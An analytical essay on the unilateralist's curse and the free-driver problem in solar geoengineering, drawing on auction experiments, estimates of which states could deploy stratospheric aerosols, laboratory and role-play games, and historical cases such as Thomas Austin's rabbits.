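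People also make the mistake when nobody else is involved. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009), subjects bid for a card whose value they can't see. If the bid is at least as high as the card's value, the subject pays the bid and receives one and a half times the value. In a simplified version, half of the cards are worth 20 and half 119. A bid of 20 wins only the cheap cards and earns 10 on each. A bid of 119 wins every card but loses 14.75 on average, because it overpays for the cheap ones. According to Esponda and Vespa, about half of the subjects in this version bid 119.

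When Charness and Levin presented the choice as a pair of lotteries, so that subjects no longer had to work out what a successful bid implied, about 80% chose correctly. Misunderstanding other people therefore can't be the whole explanation. *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse* (Louis, 2025) separates a general failure to reason about hypothetical events from a failure to see that other people's actions reflect what they know. Many participants made the first mistake, a similar share made the second, and only a minority avoided both.

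Some results are more encouraging. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) found heavy overbidding when subjects were uncertain about an object's value, but not in a strategically equivalent auction where they were uncertain about probabilities. So the way a problem is presented can matter as much as its logic. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, found that many subjects coped well with several variations of a jury game but largely failed at another.

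*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites an earlier jury experiment as evidence that people can make the correction. When a conviction required a unanimous vote, jurors sometimes voted to convict even though their own evidence suggested innocence. This is a spoiler case, since one vote to acquit blocks the conviction, and a rational juror should be reluctant to block it alone. But Esponda and Vespa point out that some jurors may just not have wanted to make the final decision. The same discomfort could make an actor in a unilateralist situation hold back without reasoning about what the others know.

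The post also cites a study of federal oil auctions in which companies bid very rationally. Experience seems to help, but slowly. *Cursed Rationalizability* reports that the winner's curse in the laboratory persists despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among bidders with a great deal of practice. Construction managers who bid for contracts in their work did no better than students, perhaps because their rules of thumb from work didn't carry over to the laboratory. Charness and Levin cite similar evidence that experienced traders mostly avoid the curse in familiar roles but often fall prey to it in unfamiliar ones.

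Most of these experiments reward private profit, so they don't show how people behave when they are trying to serve the common good. They do suggest that good intentions and intelligence aren't enough, because people learn the correction slowly and in a particular setting. An oil company can compare many bids with what it later finds underground, but a scientist may decide only once whether to publish a dangerous discovery. If the scientist holds back, nobody may ever learn whether publishing would have done harm.

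## How many actors could cool the planet alone, and whether others could stop them

Both the free-driver argument and the unilateralist's curse depend on how many actors can impose the outcome. Recent work on aircraft, costs and international politics suggests that far fewer actors could cool the planet alone than Weitzman or Armstrong had in mind. Weitzman included medium-sized economies, and Armstrong included cities.

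### What a deployment needs

Stratospheric aerosol injection means putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. Sulphur typically stays there for 12 to 18 months (Roberts, 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*), whereas in the lower atmosphere it falls as acid rain within days or weeks. Anyone who wants lasting cooling must still keep replacing the particles, probably for decades, because the carbon dioxide that causes the warming lasts much longer than they do.

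Particles released into the stratosphere near the equator spread over the whole planet, but the bottom of the stratosphere is also highest there, so aircraft in a global programme would have to fly very high in the tropics or subtropics. Smith and Wagner (2018) say in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years of Deployment* that the programme would have to lift hundreds of thousands to millions of tons of material a year to heights of up to about 20 kilometres. Airliners fly at little more than half that height.

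Inventors have suggested using balloons, rockets and hoses held up from the ground to carry aerosols to the stratosphere. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) reports a rough consensus that specially designed aircraft are the most likely method. These would need to carry heavy loads and have engines that keep running in very thin air, and no such aircraft exist today.

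The fleet would also need bases in both hemispheres, as Horton's 2024 article *Unilateral Deployment* explains on SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight. In climate models, cooling only one hemisphere pushes the tropical rain belt towards the other, which could greatly reduce rainfall in the tropics of the cooled hemisphere.

### From 8 billion dollars a year to tens of billions

Weitzman roughly estimated that cooling the planet would cost 8 billion dollars a year. Horton and colleagues put the cost of a large programme at tens of billions a year, citing Smith's *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020). Smith assumes a start in 2035 and three successive generations of new tanker aircraft. He compares programmes that would halve future warming, halt it, or return temperatures to their 2020 level. *Cooling the planet on credit*, an article from the European Corporate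 Governance Institute, suggests perhaps 10 to 20 billion dollars a year.

Some recent estimates are much lower because they cover smaller programmes. Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?* reports Smith and Wagner's estimate of 2 to 2.5 billion dollars a year, which covers only the first 15 years, while the programme is still growing.

The higher estimates weaken Barrett's argument that one country's benefit could cover the whole cost. A country that expected to lose only 2.5 billion dollars a year to climate change, the figure he cites for the United States, would have no reason to spend 20 billion. But a government that feared losing its harvests or coastal cities might value the cooling far more. Twenty billion dollars is only about 2% of the 916 billion that the United States spent on defence in 2023, so a large economy could afford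 it, though a country like Tuvalu could not.

The cost could also fall. Franke, Smith and colleagues compared six sulphur compounds and found that using hydrogen sulphide instead of sulphur dioxide could roughly halve the cost of lifting the material (summarised in the newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates, 2026). A tonne of hydrogen sulphide contains almost twice as much sulphur, so aircraft would have less to carry. However, it is flammable, and its production cost is uncertain.

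### Ten states that could build the fleet

The number of states that could cool the planet alone depends on the size of the deployment. Horton and colleagues consider one that would make the world 1°C cooler in 2050 than it would otherwise have been. They call this a PLUS deployment, for "Planetary, Large-scale, Uninterrupted, and Speedy". It would take 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year and a fleet of somewhat under a hundred to several hundred aircraft. If 100 aircraft carried 1 million tonnes a year, each would have to deliver about 27 tonnes every day.

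Only a few companies can design suitable airframes or engines for such a fleet, and they are based in the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. These companies depend heavily on their governments for money and contracts, so Horton and colleagues expect them to avoid any project that their government opposes. This also rules out a billionaire acting alone, because even a privately owned manufacturer would answer to its home government. They acknowledge that an unforeseen invention could let others build the aircraft.

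The need for access to bases narrows the list only slightly. Six of the ten states already have access to air facilities at suitable latitudes, although Russia's future access is uncertain. India may be close enough to the equator to operate from its own territory. Germany, Japan and Canada have no such access, but they have enough money and influence that they might obtain it.

Other researchers count differently. In a discussion of Horton's *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering* (2025), Douglas MacMartin of Cornell University argues that engines are harder than airframes to develop, and harder to buy from a country that doesn't want to sell them. He would remove Canada, India and Brazil from the list, leaving seven states. Smith agreed about the engines and said an earlier draft had made the same distinction. Wagner's *Geoengineering* gives a higher count, of dozens of countries,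 based partly on a comparison of the technology's cost with military budgets.

| Test of capability | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Could afford it (Wagner) | Dozens |
| Has a company that makes suitable airframes or engines (Horton and colleagues) | 10 |
| Has a company that makes suitable engines (MacMartin) | 7 |
| Could proceed against strong opposition (Horton and colleagues) | 2 |

Wagner's count is compatible with the others. Dozens of countries might be able to pay for a fleet, but most would need another state to let its companies sell them the aircraft. Those countries could not cool the planet alone, so they are not capable actors in the sense the free-driver argument requires.

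### Two states that could withstand opposition

In the last step of their argument, Horton and colleagues describe today's world as bipolar, meaning that two states are far stronger than all the others. By the measure they use, China has a larger economy than the United States, but it spends about a third as much on its military. In 1970, the Soviet Union spent slightly more on its military than the United States did but had less than half the economic output. India's economy, the third largest, is less than half the size of China's.

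Horton and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical Indian deployment that both superpowers, the United States and China, oppose. China could stop exporting the ingredients that India's large pharmaceutical industry needs, and press Russia, which supplies much of India's military equipment. Either superpower could attack India's digital networks. Horton and colleagues conclude that India would almost certainly give way, and that only the United States and China could proceed against strong opposition. They consider it impossible to know in advance whether either could stop the other.

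*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, has since reported a researcher's similar finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the earth's temperature.

If this is right, Weitzman's equilibrium changes. Suppose the two superpowers are the nations in the earlier five-nation example that want 0.5 and 1 degrees of cooling. If neither can stop the other, the superpower that wants 1 degree decides for everyone, instead of the nation that wants 2. The world gets 1 degree of cooling, and the average loss falls from 0.945 to 0.395. If each can stop the other from going further, the superpower that wants 0.5 degrees decides. The world gets 0.5 degrees, and the loss falls to 0.220.

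The unilateralist's curse also weakens. Cutting the number of naive states from ten to two lowers the chance that a harmful initiative worth −1 goes ahead from 82.2% to 29.2%. If each of the two can block the other, the chance drops to 2.5%, but mutual blocking would also prevent 29.2% of good initiatives worth +1.

States with the power to stop a deployment may still fail to stop it. The United States and China both voted for United Nations sanctions against North Korea's nuclear programme, yet North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. A poor and isolated state can apparently resist both superpowers if it cares enough. Cooling the planet would be harder to sustain under such pressure, because it requires large aircraft to fly from distant bases for decades, whereas North Korea tested its weapons underground on its own territory.

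Horton and colleagues also assume that the superpowers care about the outcome. They acknowledge that other states would have more freedom if neither superpower felt strongly about solar geoengineering, and neither has an official position on it.

### Smaller, slower and polar deployments

Horton and colleagues call their scenario extreme and do not recommend it. It would add about 0.5°C of cooling per decade, which they say is fast enough to create obvious risks. MacMartin disputes this. The world is warming by almost 0.25°C per decade, so the net effect would be cooling at about the same rate. After ten years, temperatures would be back to their level a decade before the programme began. Horton accepted that he and his co-authors might have overstated the risks, and said this could make the scenario more relevant to policy.

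By MacMartin's figures, the more modest goal of holding the temperature steady would take only about half as much cooling, so it might need roughly half as many aircraft. This would still be a large industrial project, and the lower goal alone would probably not add many countries to the list.

A small first deployment could matter more than a full programme. Horton and colleagues describe one large enough to change the stratosphere measurably but small enough for the state responsible to claim that it causes no significant harm abroad. All ten technically capable states could begin such a deployment, and the superpowers might not think it worth a confrontation. Once it was under way, other governments might change their views about going further. The two-state result therefore applies to completing a large programme, while as many as ten states might be able to start one.

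Polar deployment is easier to engineer because the stratosphere begins lower near the poles. Ocean Visions' *State of Approach* puts the minimum injection height there at 12 to 13 kilometres, and SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* says modified versions of existing aircraft could do the job. The same planes could serve both poles, because each needs shade only during its six months of summer sun. But Smith told Harvard Magazine (*Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points*, 2024) that only the largest economies could afford even polar deployment.

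According to Ocean Visions, particles released near the poles can cool the Arctic more than other regions, but nobody can confine their effects to one region. Distant countries would still have reasons to object to a polar programme, so the political obstacles would remain even if the aircraft were easier to obtain.

### Coalitions, rising powers and prestige

A state that is too weak to act alone can look for partners. Horton argues in an article for SRM360 that a powerful country would probably do the same, or seek a global agreement, to avoid opposition. Finding partners wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a coalition can also impose its choice on everyone else. *Challenges and Opportunities of Solar Geoengineering for Climate Governance* (Furini and Finus, 2026) defines the free-driver problem to include "a single nation or small group of nations" that acts without international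 consent.

Some coalitions could benefit people outside them. In preliminary results from 1,833 scenarios, Andreoni and colleagues found that coalitions centred between the equator and 15 degrees north did best, keeping economic losses from exceeding those of a world with 1.5°C of warming. Coalitions with several major powers also tended to increase welfare, except those that included both the United States and China. By Horton and colleagues' reasoning, a coalition that left out either country could face opposition from that country.

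The balance of power may also change. Some observers expect India to catch up with the two superpowers, which would add at least one more state able to resist opposition. Horton and colleagues assume the world will stay bipolar until at least mid-century, which covers the build-up in their scenario. But the cooling might have to continue long afterwards, when other states could have the power to interfere and to start programmes of their own.

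Governments might also want to cool the planet for reasons unrelated to temperature. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, argues that a conspicuous programme that few others could match would show off a country's power, and that competition for status would make larger deployments more likely. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that states and companies increasingly appear to be pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage. Such motives could lead a government to accept risks that the climate benefits alone would not justify.

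### Sanctions and force

Horton's SRM360 article lists ways other countries might punish a state that acted alone, including trade sanctions, diplomatic isolation and perhaps military strikes. These penalties would fall on that state immediately, while the benefits of cooling would be uncertain, take years to appear and be shared with the rest of the world. He concludes that a rational government would be unlikely to go ahead alone.

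Opponents would probably have time to act. SRM360 says the aircraft would take many years to develop, and Smith and Wagner think a programme would be unlikely to stay secret. Before the first flight, other governments could threaten sanctions or refuse to sell engines.

But sanctions have a free-rider problem. Each country that imposes them loses trade, while successful sanctions benefit everyone who dislikes the cooling, so each country would prefer to leave sanctions to others. A superpower can avoid this problem if it is willing to accept the lost trade alone. Horton also suggests that countries could make the threat more believable by planning and announcing a joint response in advance.

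The cost-benefit argument is weakest for a state that already faces disaster. If rising heat threatened millions of its people, its government might accept years of sanctions. However, only a few of the states most exposed to heat could build the fleet.

### Cancelling the cooling

Opponents could use counter-geoengineering instead of punishing the free driver. They might release gases that trap heat, such as fluorocarbons, or remove the reflective particles.

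Removing the particles seems to work only partially. The newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2025) describes a modelling study in which Jones, Haywood and colleagues added coarse calcite, a mineral, to make the particles grow and fall out faster. This reduced the amount of aerosol by 30–40% and the cooling by about 30%. A determined free driver that wanted 2 degrees of cooling could make up for this loss by aiming for about 2.9 degrees, which would take roughly 43% more cooling effort. If particles are cheap, removing them would add to the free driver's expenses but not stop it.

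A stronger countermeasure would change the outcome. Suppose that country D wants 2 degrees of cooling and country A wants none. D adds g degrees of cooling, A cancels c degrees, and the result is y = g − c. Each country's loss is half the square of the gap between y and what it wants, plus 0.05 times the square of its own effort, g or c. Each country minimises its loss when

2 − y = 0.1g for D, and y = 0.1c for A.

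Therefore g = 10(2 − y) and c = 10y. Substituting these into y = g − c gives y = 20 − 20y, so y is 20/21, or about 0.95 degrees. D adds about 10.5 degrees of cooling and A cancels about 9.5. The table compares this contest with three alternatives.

| Outcome | Resulting cooling | Loss to D | Loss to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| D acts and A has no countermeasure | 1.82 | 0.18 | 1.65 |
| Both act against each other | 0.95 | 6.04 | 4.99 |
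| Neither acts | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Both agree on 1 degree, which D provides | 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

If other countries have no countermeasure, the free driver gets nearly everything it wants. If it expects a contest, it would rather do nothing or accept a compromise, so a country that could never have outvoted it can force it to negotiate.

A would also lose from the contest, three times as much as it would by accepting D's original choice. If D stopped at 1.82 degrees, A would gain by cancelling most of that cooling, but if A expected D to keep adding to it, A might prefer not to start. The threat is therefore credible only if D believes A would go ahead anyway. The figures are extreme because each extra degree is cheap, and real countries would reach physical limits long before 10 degrees.

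In the more general model of Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, the countries may enter an escalating contest, reach a treaty under which neither side intervenes, or cool the planet cooperatively. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* reports that some researchers expect countermeasures to make unilateral deployment less likely, but at the risk of "dangerous brinkmanship".

The choice of countermeasure affects how dangerous that would be. Many fluorocarbons remain in the air for decades or longer. If A released enough to cancel D's cooling and D then stopped, D's particles would disappear within a few years, but the warming from A's fluorocarbons would continue.

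### Termination shock

Stopping a large deployment suddenly would be dangerous even if no one used a countermeasure. The particles offset warming that greenhouse gases would otherwise cause, and that warming returns quickly once the particles are gone. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* lists this effect, called termination shock, among the standard objections to the technology and describes the warming as rapid and catastrophic.

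The particles' short lifetime explains the speed. If they last 12 to 18 months on average and disappear at a steady proportional rate, only 5–14% remain after three years. The temperature responds more slowly, but if 1°C of hidden warming returned over ten years, on top of the present trend of about 0.25°C per decade, the world would warm about five times as fast as it does now.

This makes it harder for others to use force. If a programme added 0.5°C of cooling per decade, it would offset only about 0.1°C of warming after two years, so bombing the aircraft then would do little damage to the climate. After twenty years it would offset 1°C, and bombing them would cause rapid warming that the attackers would suffer along with everyone else. The threat to destroy the fleet therefore becomes less believable as the programme grows. States that want to prevent a large deployment have to act while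 it is small, which is also when it does the least harm and they have the weakest grounds for intervening.

The danger also affects the country doing the cooling, which cannot safely abandon the programme if costs rise, sanctions become painful or harmful side effects appear. ECGI compares cooling to a financial option that creates a growing liability once someone uses it. A gradual reduction over several decades would avoid the shock, but the country would have to keep its aircraft flying throughout.

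Another state could take over if a war or an economic collapse grounded the original fleet. The particles already in the air would keep cooling the planet for some months, which would be enough time if that state had suitable aircraft ready. A reserve fleet would therefore protect against termination shock, but it would also give a second state the means to cool the planet as it wished.

### What private actors have done

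Several private actors have tried to change the climate, or prepared to, without waiting for international agreement. In 2012 the American businessman Russ George helped to spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific Ocean off western Canada. Iron feeds plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, and some of that carbon may sink into the deep ocean. Global emissions are about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. To offset 1% of that, each tonne of George's iron sulphate would have had to lock away 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than any ocean experiment has shown.

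Make Sunsets, an American startup founded by Luke Iseman and Andrew Song in 2022, uses balloons to release sulphur dioxide. It sells "cooling credits" based on its own estimates of the cooling effect. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports that it had 527,318 dollars in cash at the start of December 2026, which the company estimated would last 13 months. It took in 32,265 dollars in October, its first profitable month, and 10,328 dollars in November, when it gained 36 customers. Nobody has independently audited these figures.

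Make Sunsets' cash would pay for less than half an hour of a global programme costing 10 billion dollars a year. Lifting 1 million tonnes of material a year with balloons that each carried 5 kilograms would take 200 million launches, or almost 550,000 a day. The company has stayed in business despite international controversy and attention from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its survival is only weak evidence that governments would tolerate a larger programme, since its releases are too small to give them much reason to act.

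Stardust, a US–Israeli company, has much more money. According to Solar Geoengineering Updates (October 2025), it had just raised 60 million dollars, the largest venture investment so far in a company working on sunlight reflection. That brought its total funding to 75 million. It planned to start controlled outdoor experiments as early as April 2026 and aimed to build a working system by 2030. Even so, 75 million dollars would cover less than three days of a programme costing 10 billion a year.

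Stardust matters more for what it might invent. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company and a Columbia University law professor, proposes engineered solid particles as an alternative to sulphate. It presents the technology as an interim measure while countries reduce emissions, and discusses how several states could coordinate its use. Horton and colleagues consider solid particles less certain than sulphate, because researchers would first have to show that the particles work. If they worked and were lighter to carry or easier to disperse, more countries might be able to build a suitable fleet.

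The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026) finds that funding for solar geoengineering grew more than tenfold between 2020 and 2025. Private funding reached new peaks in 2024 and 2025, and most private funders had strong ties to the technology industry. A privately funded company could develop the particles before any government had decided to use them, but it would still need a state's permission and aircraft to cool the planet.

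## How people behave when any one of them can set the level

In Weitzman's model, the free driver keeps adding particles until it gets the climate it wants, whatever this does to everyone else. Real decision-makers might stop sooner, out of fairness or fear of retaliation. The evidence comes from laboratory games that students play for money and from exercises in which experts act as governments.

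### Free driving in the laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, turned Weitzman's model into a game for 144 undergraduates at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two that had to agree on every decision, a rough imitation of how governments decide. The instructions never mentioned the climate. In the basic version, which half the students played throughout, each team chose how many units to "produce", from 0 to 15, and G was the total across all teams.

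If a team produced g units and wanted the total to be G*, its earnings for the round, in tokens worth half a cent, were

150 − 4g − 10|G − G*|.

An extra unit cost a team 4 tokens but saved it 10 as long as the total was below the level it wanted, so any team that wanted a higher total gained by producing more. A team that wanted a lower total could do nothing, because nobody could remove units.

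Teams played in pairs for ten rounds and then in groups of six for fifteen. In each group of six, two teams wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. All the teams knew these figures and, after each round, saw what the others had produced, but they could not talk to one another.

The best total for a group of six is 6, the middle preference. At that total, the teams earn 716 tokens between them, which is 900 minus 24 for production and 160 for missing their preferred levels. Theory predicts a total of 10, at which they earn 620 tokens (900 − 40 − 240).

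The average total was 9.8, and the two teams that wanted 10 produced 86% of it. Each would have preferred the other to pay, but they split the production roughly equally. Group earnings were 82% of the best possible, a little below the predicted 87%. Teams that wanted 10 earned an average of 115 tokens a round, compared with 70 for teams that wanted 2.

Fairness hardly restrained the free drivers. Moving the total from 6 to 10 earned each of the two keenest teams 32 tokens, or 16 cents, and cost each of the other four teams 20 cents. Abatayo and colleagues note that people are more generous in many dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. They suggest that deciding in teams, starting with equal amounts and playing repeatedly may all have reduced generosity.

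However, the group still earned more with a free driver than the 540 tokens it would have earned with no production. The teams that wanted 6 would also have preferred a total of 10 to a total of 0.

These payoffs made free driving profitable by design, so the experiment can't show whether any state would gain from cooling the planet. It does show that people who stand to gain from free driving notice the opportunity and take it. The result for larger groups comes from only six groups of students at one university.

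### When teams could cancel each other's efforts

The other 72 students played a version with countermeasures, in which a team could also subtract up to 15 units at the same cost of 4 tokens per unit. Theory predicts that the keenest teams will add as much as they can, the least keen will subtract as much as they can, and the middle teams will bring the total to 6. The group would reach the best total but waste so much effort that it would earn only 67% of the most it could.

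The average total was 5.97, almost exactly as predicted, but totals varied widely. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or below in about 23%, and 15 or above in about 16%. Groups earned just 34% of the best possible amount, less than half of what they would have earned by doing nothing. The teams that wanted 6 earned an average of 67 tokens a round, compared with 109 in the basic version, even though countermeasures were supposed to benefit them.

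The swings cost the groups twice as much as the wasted effort did. Abatayo and colleagues think that some teams used less than their full strength to avoid escalation, which made it harder for everyone else to predict the total. The swings shrank with experience but never disappeared. Unresolved disagreements within teams may also have caused some of the instability, since they affected 16% of group outcomes in this version and 3% in the basic one.

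This result counts against relying on countermeasures to control a free driver. But the teams could not announce a threat or propose a truce, so the experiment mainly tested the effects of using countermeasures. Their value as a deterrent, which matters more in the theory, remains largely untested.

### Paying the free driver to stop

Weitzman hoped to control the free driver with a vote. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, tested whether the other countries could pay it to do less. They compared the original basic sessions with new ones in which 192 more students could make or receive payments. Offers were binding, so a team that met the conditions received the money automatically.

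If the total drops from 10 to 6, each of the two keenest teams loses 40 tokens by missing its preferred level but saves 8 on production. Each therefore needs at least 32 tokens in compensation, or 64 for the two together. The other four teams each gain 40 from the lower total, so no single team can cover the whole payment from its gain, but any two can. Each would rather let the others pay. Paying the free driver therefore brings back the free-rider problem that Weitzman thought countries could avoid.

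In one version, any team could offer any other team a payment of 1 to 150 tokens for almost any level of production. In the second, teams that wanted less production chose from a short list of payments and targets, and the two teams that wanted the most production were paid only if both met the target. The table compares the results for groups of six.

| Situation | Average total | Group earnings per round | Share of best possible |
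|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 6 | 716 | 100% |
| Nobody produces | 0 | 540 | 75% |
| Basic game | 9.8 | 586 | 82% |
| Any team can make any offer | 9.5 | 605 | 85% |
| Short list of offers | 8.2 | 633 | 88% |
| Countermeasures, no payments | 6.0 | about 245 | 34% |

Free-form offers made no statistically significant difference. The short list reduced the total and raised earnings by about 8%, but 10 was still the most common outcome. Many offers were not worth making or not worth accepting, and teams sometimes ignored good ones. Even with the short list, payments took place only 28% of the time in groups of six, compared with 48% in pairs. Ghidoni and colleagues found that the shorter list of choices explained the improvement better than negotiation in blocs.

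In the University of Bologna's *Solar geoengineering to cool the earth*, Marco Casari, one of the researchers, compares such experiments to testing an aircraft prototype in a wind tunnel to find design flaws. On this view, we learn more from the failure of the payments than from the free driving. The teams knew one another's preferences and could not break a deal, yet they missed most of the possible gain. Real governments would have neither advantage. They could talk, however, and Ghidoni and colleagues do not know how much difference that would make.

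Climate Strategies' *Solar geoengineering governance and parametric insurance* describes a proposal for payments in the other direction, in which the countries that deploy geoengineering compensate those that might suffer from it. The proposal assumes that penalties from other countries could deter unilateral cooling, so supporters of cooling would have to win those countries over. In the Bologna games, the teams keenest on cooling faced no such penalties and could demand payment for restraint.

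These games also left out emission cuts, so they cannot test Millard-Ball's idea that the threat of geoengineering might encourage such cuts. In a behavioural experiment that Cherry and colleagues published in 2022, merely having the option to use geoengineering seemed to increase efforts to cut emissions, which gives the idea some support.

### Role-players and the Queen Mary exercise

Role-playing exercises allow responses that laboratory games leave out. At a 2017 conference in Berlin, one participant in a dice-based game tried to alter the climate. Reactions ranged from silent endorsement to a threat of nuclear war, according to Reuters' *Games offer familiar structures designed to allow us to play*. By 2021, the journal *Futures* had published a collection of lessons from such exercises, according to Vanderbilt University's *How will the global community react if vulnerable nations pioneer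 solar radiation* (2021).

A more recent exercise, at Queen Mary University of London, dealt with the period before anyone deploys solar geoengineering. Danielle Young, who teaches international relations at the University of Leeds, organised it. According to *Geoingegneria solare, a Londra un gioco di guerra finisce male*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, a few dozen scientists, military officers, former officials and experts in international relations represented governments, environmental charities, indigenous groups and technology companies. They formed an emergency United Nations committee that met three times, with the meetings set in the present, September 2027 and September 2028, and none of them knew all the facts.

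At the first meeting, the American and Chinese players refused to sign anything that would limit research in their national interest or give the other side an advantage. Jeffrey Nielsen, a US officer who played a security official, thought only an agreement that favoured China would be worse than no agreement.

The Russian players then received an invented intelligence report about an aircraft near the Bering Strait, supposedly part of a secret American programme. The American players called it disinformation and began to suspect China, which had tried to add a clause against retroactive sanctions. China had also offered to exchange technology with the player representing SpaceX, who told the Americans. The Americans demanded an international investigation, accusations multiplied, and delegations walked out. Nielsen regarded this as a huge victory, while the Canadian delegate called it a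 humiliating defeat. Young later revealed that China had conducted no experiments in the game.

The later meetings went no better, according to CHIP's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), a Polish summary of a report in Wired. News of climate disasters barely changed the players' positions, and they often ignored expert evidence about the effects of geoengineering. A fictional charity with money from the fossil-fuel industry claimed to support independent research but obstructed cooperation. The third meeting also ended without an agreement.

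The players were afraid that a rival would get ahead. None of them pushed for a cooler planet than the others wanted, as Weitzman's free driver would, or overestimated the benefits of cooling, as an actor under the unilateralist's curse would. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* criticises many game-theory models and scenario exercises for assuming that states will use geoengineering for the sake of the climate, when they may want security or commercial advantage. The Bologna payoffs rest on the same assumption, because teams cared only about the total and their own costs.

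The exercise also challenges Armstrong's expectation that long negotiations before a deployment would make governments share what they know. The delegates left the talks more suspicious of one another, partly because of a programme that did not exist.

But a single exercise cannot show how likely this is. The organisers planted the false report, and with different players or no report the talks might have succeeded. Young was also interested in conflict before the exercise was reported, and *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, by Möller and Young, calls for more attention to exactly this kind of scenario. *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a British International Studies Association (BISA) conference abstract, describes a similar series of simulations that looked for points where governance might fail instead of steering players towards a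 solution. Such simulations can help show how talks could break down, but not how often they would. CHIP reports that the organisers did not present the result as a prediction.

### Results that would change minds

Horton expects sanctions to deter a state from cooling the planet alone. The Bologna game could test this if teams could pay to punish one another. The keenest teams each gain 32 tokens by moving the total from 6 to 10, so a penalty larger than that should stop them. If the other teams reliably imposed such penalties and the keenest teams then stopped at 6, free driving would look much less likely among actors who can retaliate. If each team left the punishing to others, as many did with payments, Horton's argument would depend on a superpower willing to act alone.

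The result would still come from students playing for a few euros. Stronger evidence about states would be a case where a government could cheaply impose something it badly wanted on the rest of the world, and either did so despite a credible threat of sanctions or gave it up because of that threat.

No published experiment appears to have tested the unilateralist's curse directly. The Bologna games could not test it because every team knew the payoffs and so could not misjudge them. A suitable experiment would give each player a private, imperfect estimate of a project's value to the whole group, let any player start it, and pay everyone the same amount based on the project's true value.

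The two sides would expect different results as groups grew. The table uses the earlier model, with normally distributed values and errors, to show how often a project worth −1 would go ahead. Naive players act on any favourable estimate, while careful players all use the same threshold, the best one for a group of their size.

| Players able to start the project | Naive players | Careful players |
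|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 12% |
| 5 | 58% | 8% |
| 20 | 97% | about 5% |

If the rate rose steeply with group size, that would support Bostrom and colleagues' case for a norm against acting alone. If it stayed level or fell, people would already be making most of the correction themselves, and adding a norm could make them too cautious. The earlier voting and auction experiments suggest a rise, although their subjects were playing for private gain.

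## What the record of hazardous discoveries and releases shows

The stakes in real cases are higher than the few euros that players risk in an experiment. People have released organisms and published weapons research that nobody could take back. To judge whether the unilateralist's curse explains such a case, we need to know who else could have acted, who refused and why, what the actor believed and stood to gain, and what followed.

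### Thomas Austin's rabbits

Bostrom and colleagues treat Austin's rabbits as a clear example of a harmful unilateral act, because many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before he did in 1859. Many people had already brought in rabbits of some kind. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) cites records of more than 90 earlier importations to the mainland. At least 30% of these were recorded as releases into the wild, which makes at least 27 releases in about seventy years. Some founded local populations, but none spread across the continent.

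Alves and colleagues compared the genes of 187 rabbits, 62 of them from mainland Australia, and found that 57 of the 62 belonged to a single genetic group that stretched over thousands of kilometres. If new pasture or a shortage of predators had been the only trigger for the rabbits' spread, several of the existing populations should have expanded. The group's diversity fell with distance from Austin's estate in Victoria, and its rare gene variants matched those of rabbits in south-west England, where his family had caught the animals. Some earlier studies had found several origins, but the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australia rabbit plague puzzle* points out that they had not sampled the ancestral European and domestic populations.

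The earlier imports were mostly domestic rabbits. Austin's 24 included wild ones, and Alves and colleagues know of no other record of anyone releasing wild rabbits on the mainland. They argue that this wild ancestry suited Austin's rabbits to the Australian landscape. Rabbits now affect 322 threatened species in Australia and cost its farmers more than 200 million Australian dollars a year, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*.

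Austin's belief that a few rabbits could do little harm was more reasonable than it now sounds, because seventy years of experience seemed to support it. But that experience was weaker evidence than it looked. Even if each release had a 5% chance of starting an invasion, there would be about a one in four chance that 27 releases in a row would start none.

The case shows that one person can impose a lasting harm on a continent, but it fits the curse poorly. No one is known to have considered releasing wild rabbits and refused because of the danger. *The Changing Legal Status of Cats in Australia* says that land management in that period let people introduce species "with impunity". Austin seems to have shared a common error, so a vote among landowners might well have approved his plan. The model also assumes that an act has the same value whoever carries it out, but Austin wanted rabbits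 to hunt, and his animals differed from everyone else's.

### The virus that New Zealand refused

Rabbits became pests in New Zealand too, and farmers wanted to use a virus against them. According to Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, a group that included ten regional councils applied in mid-1996 to release rabbit haemorrhagic disease. The deputy director-general of agriculture refused in July 1997. Somebody smuggled the disease in anyway, and by late August it was killing rabbits in Central Otago.

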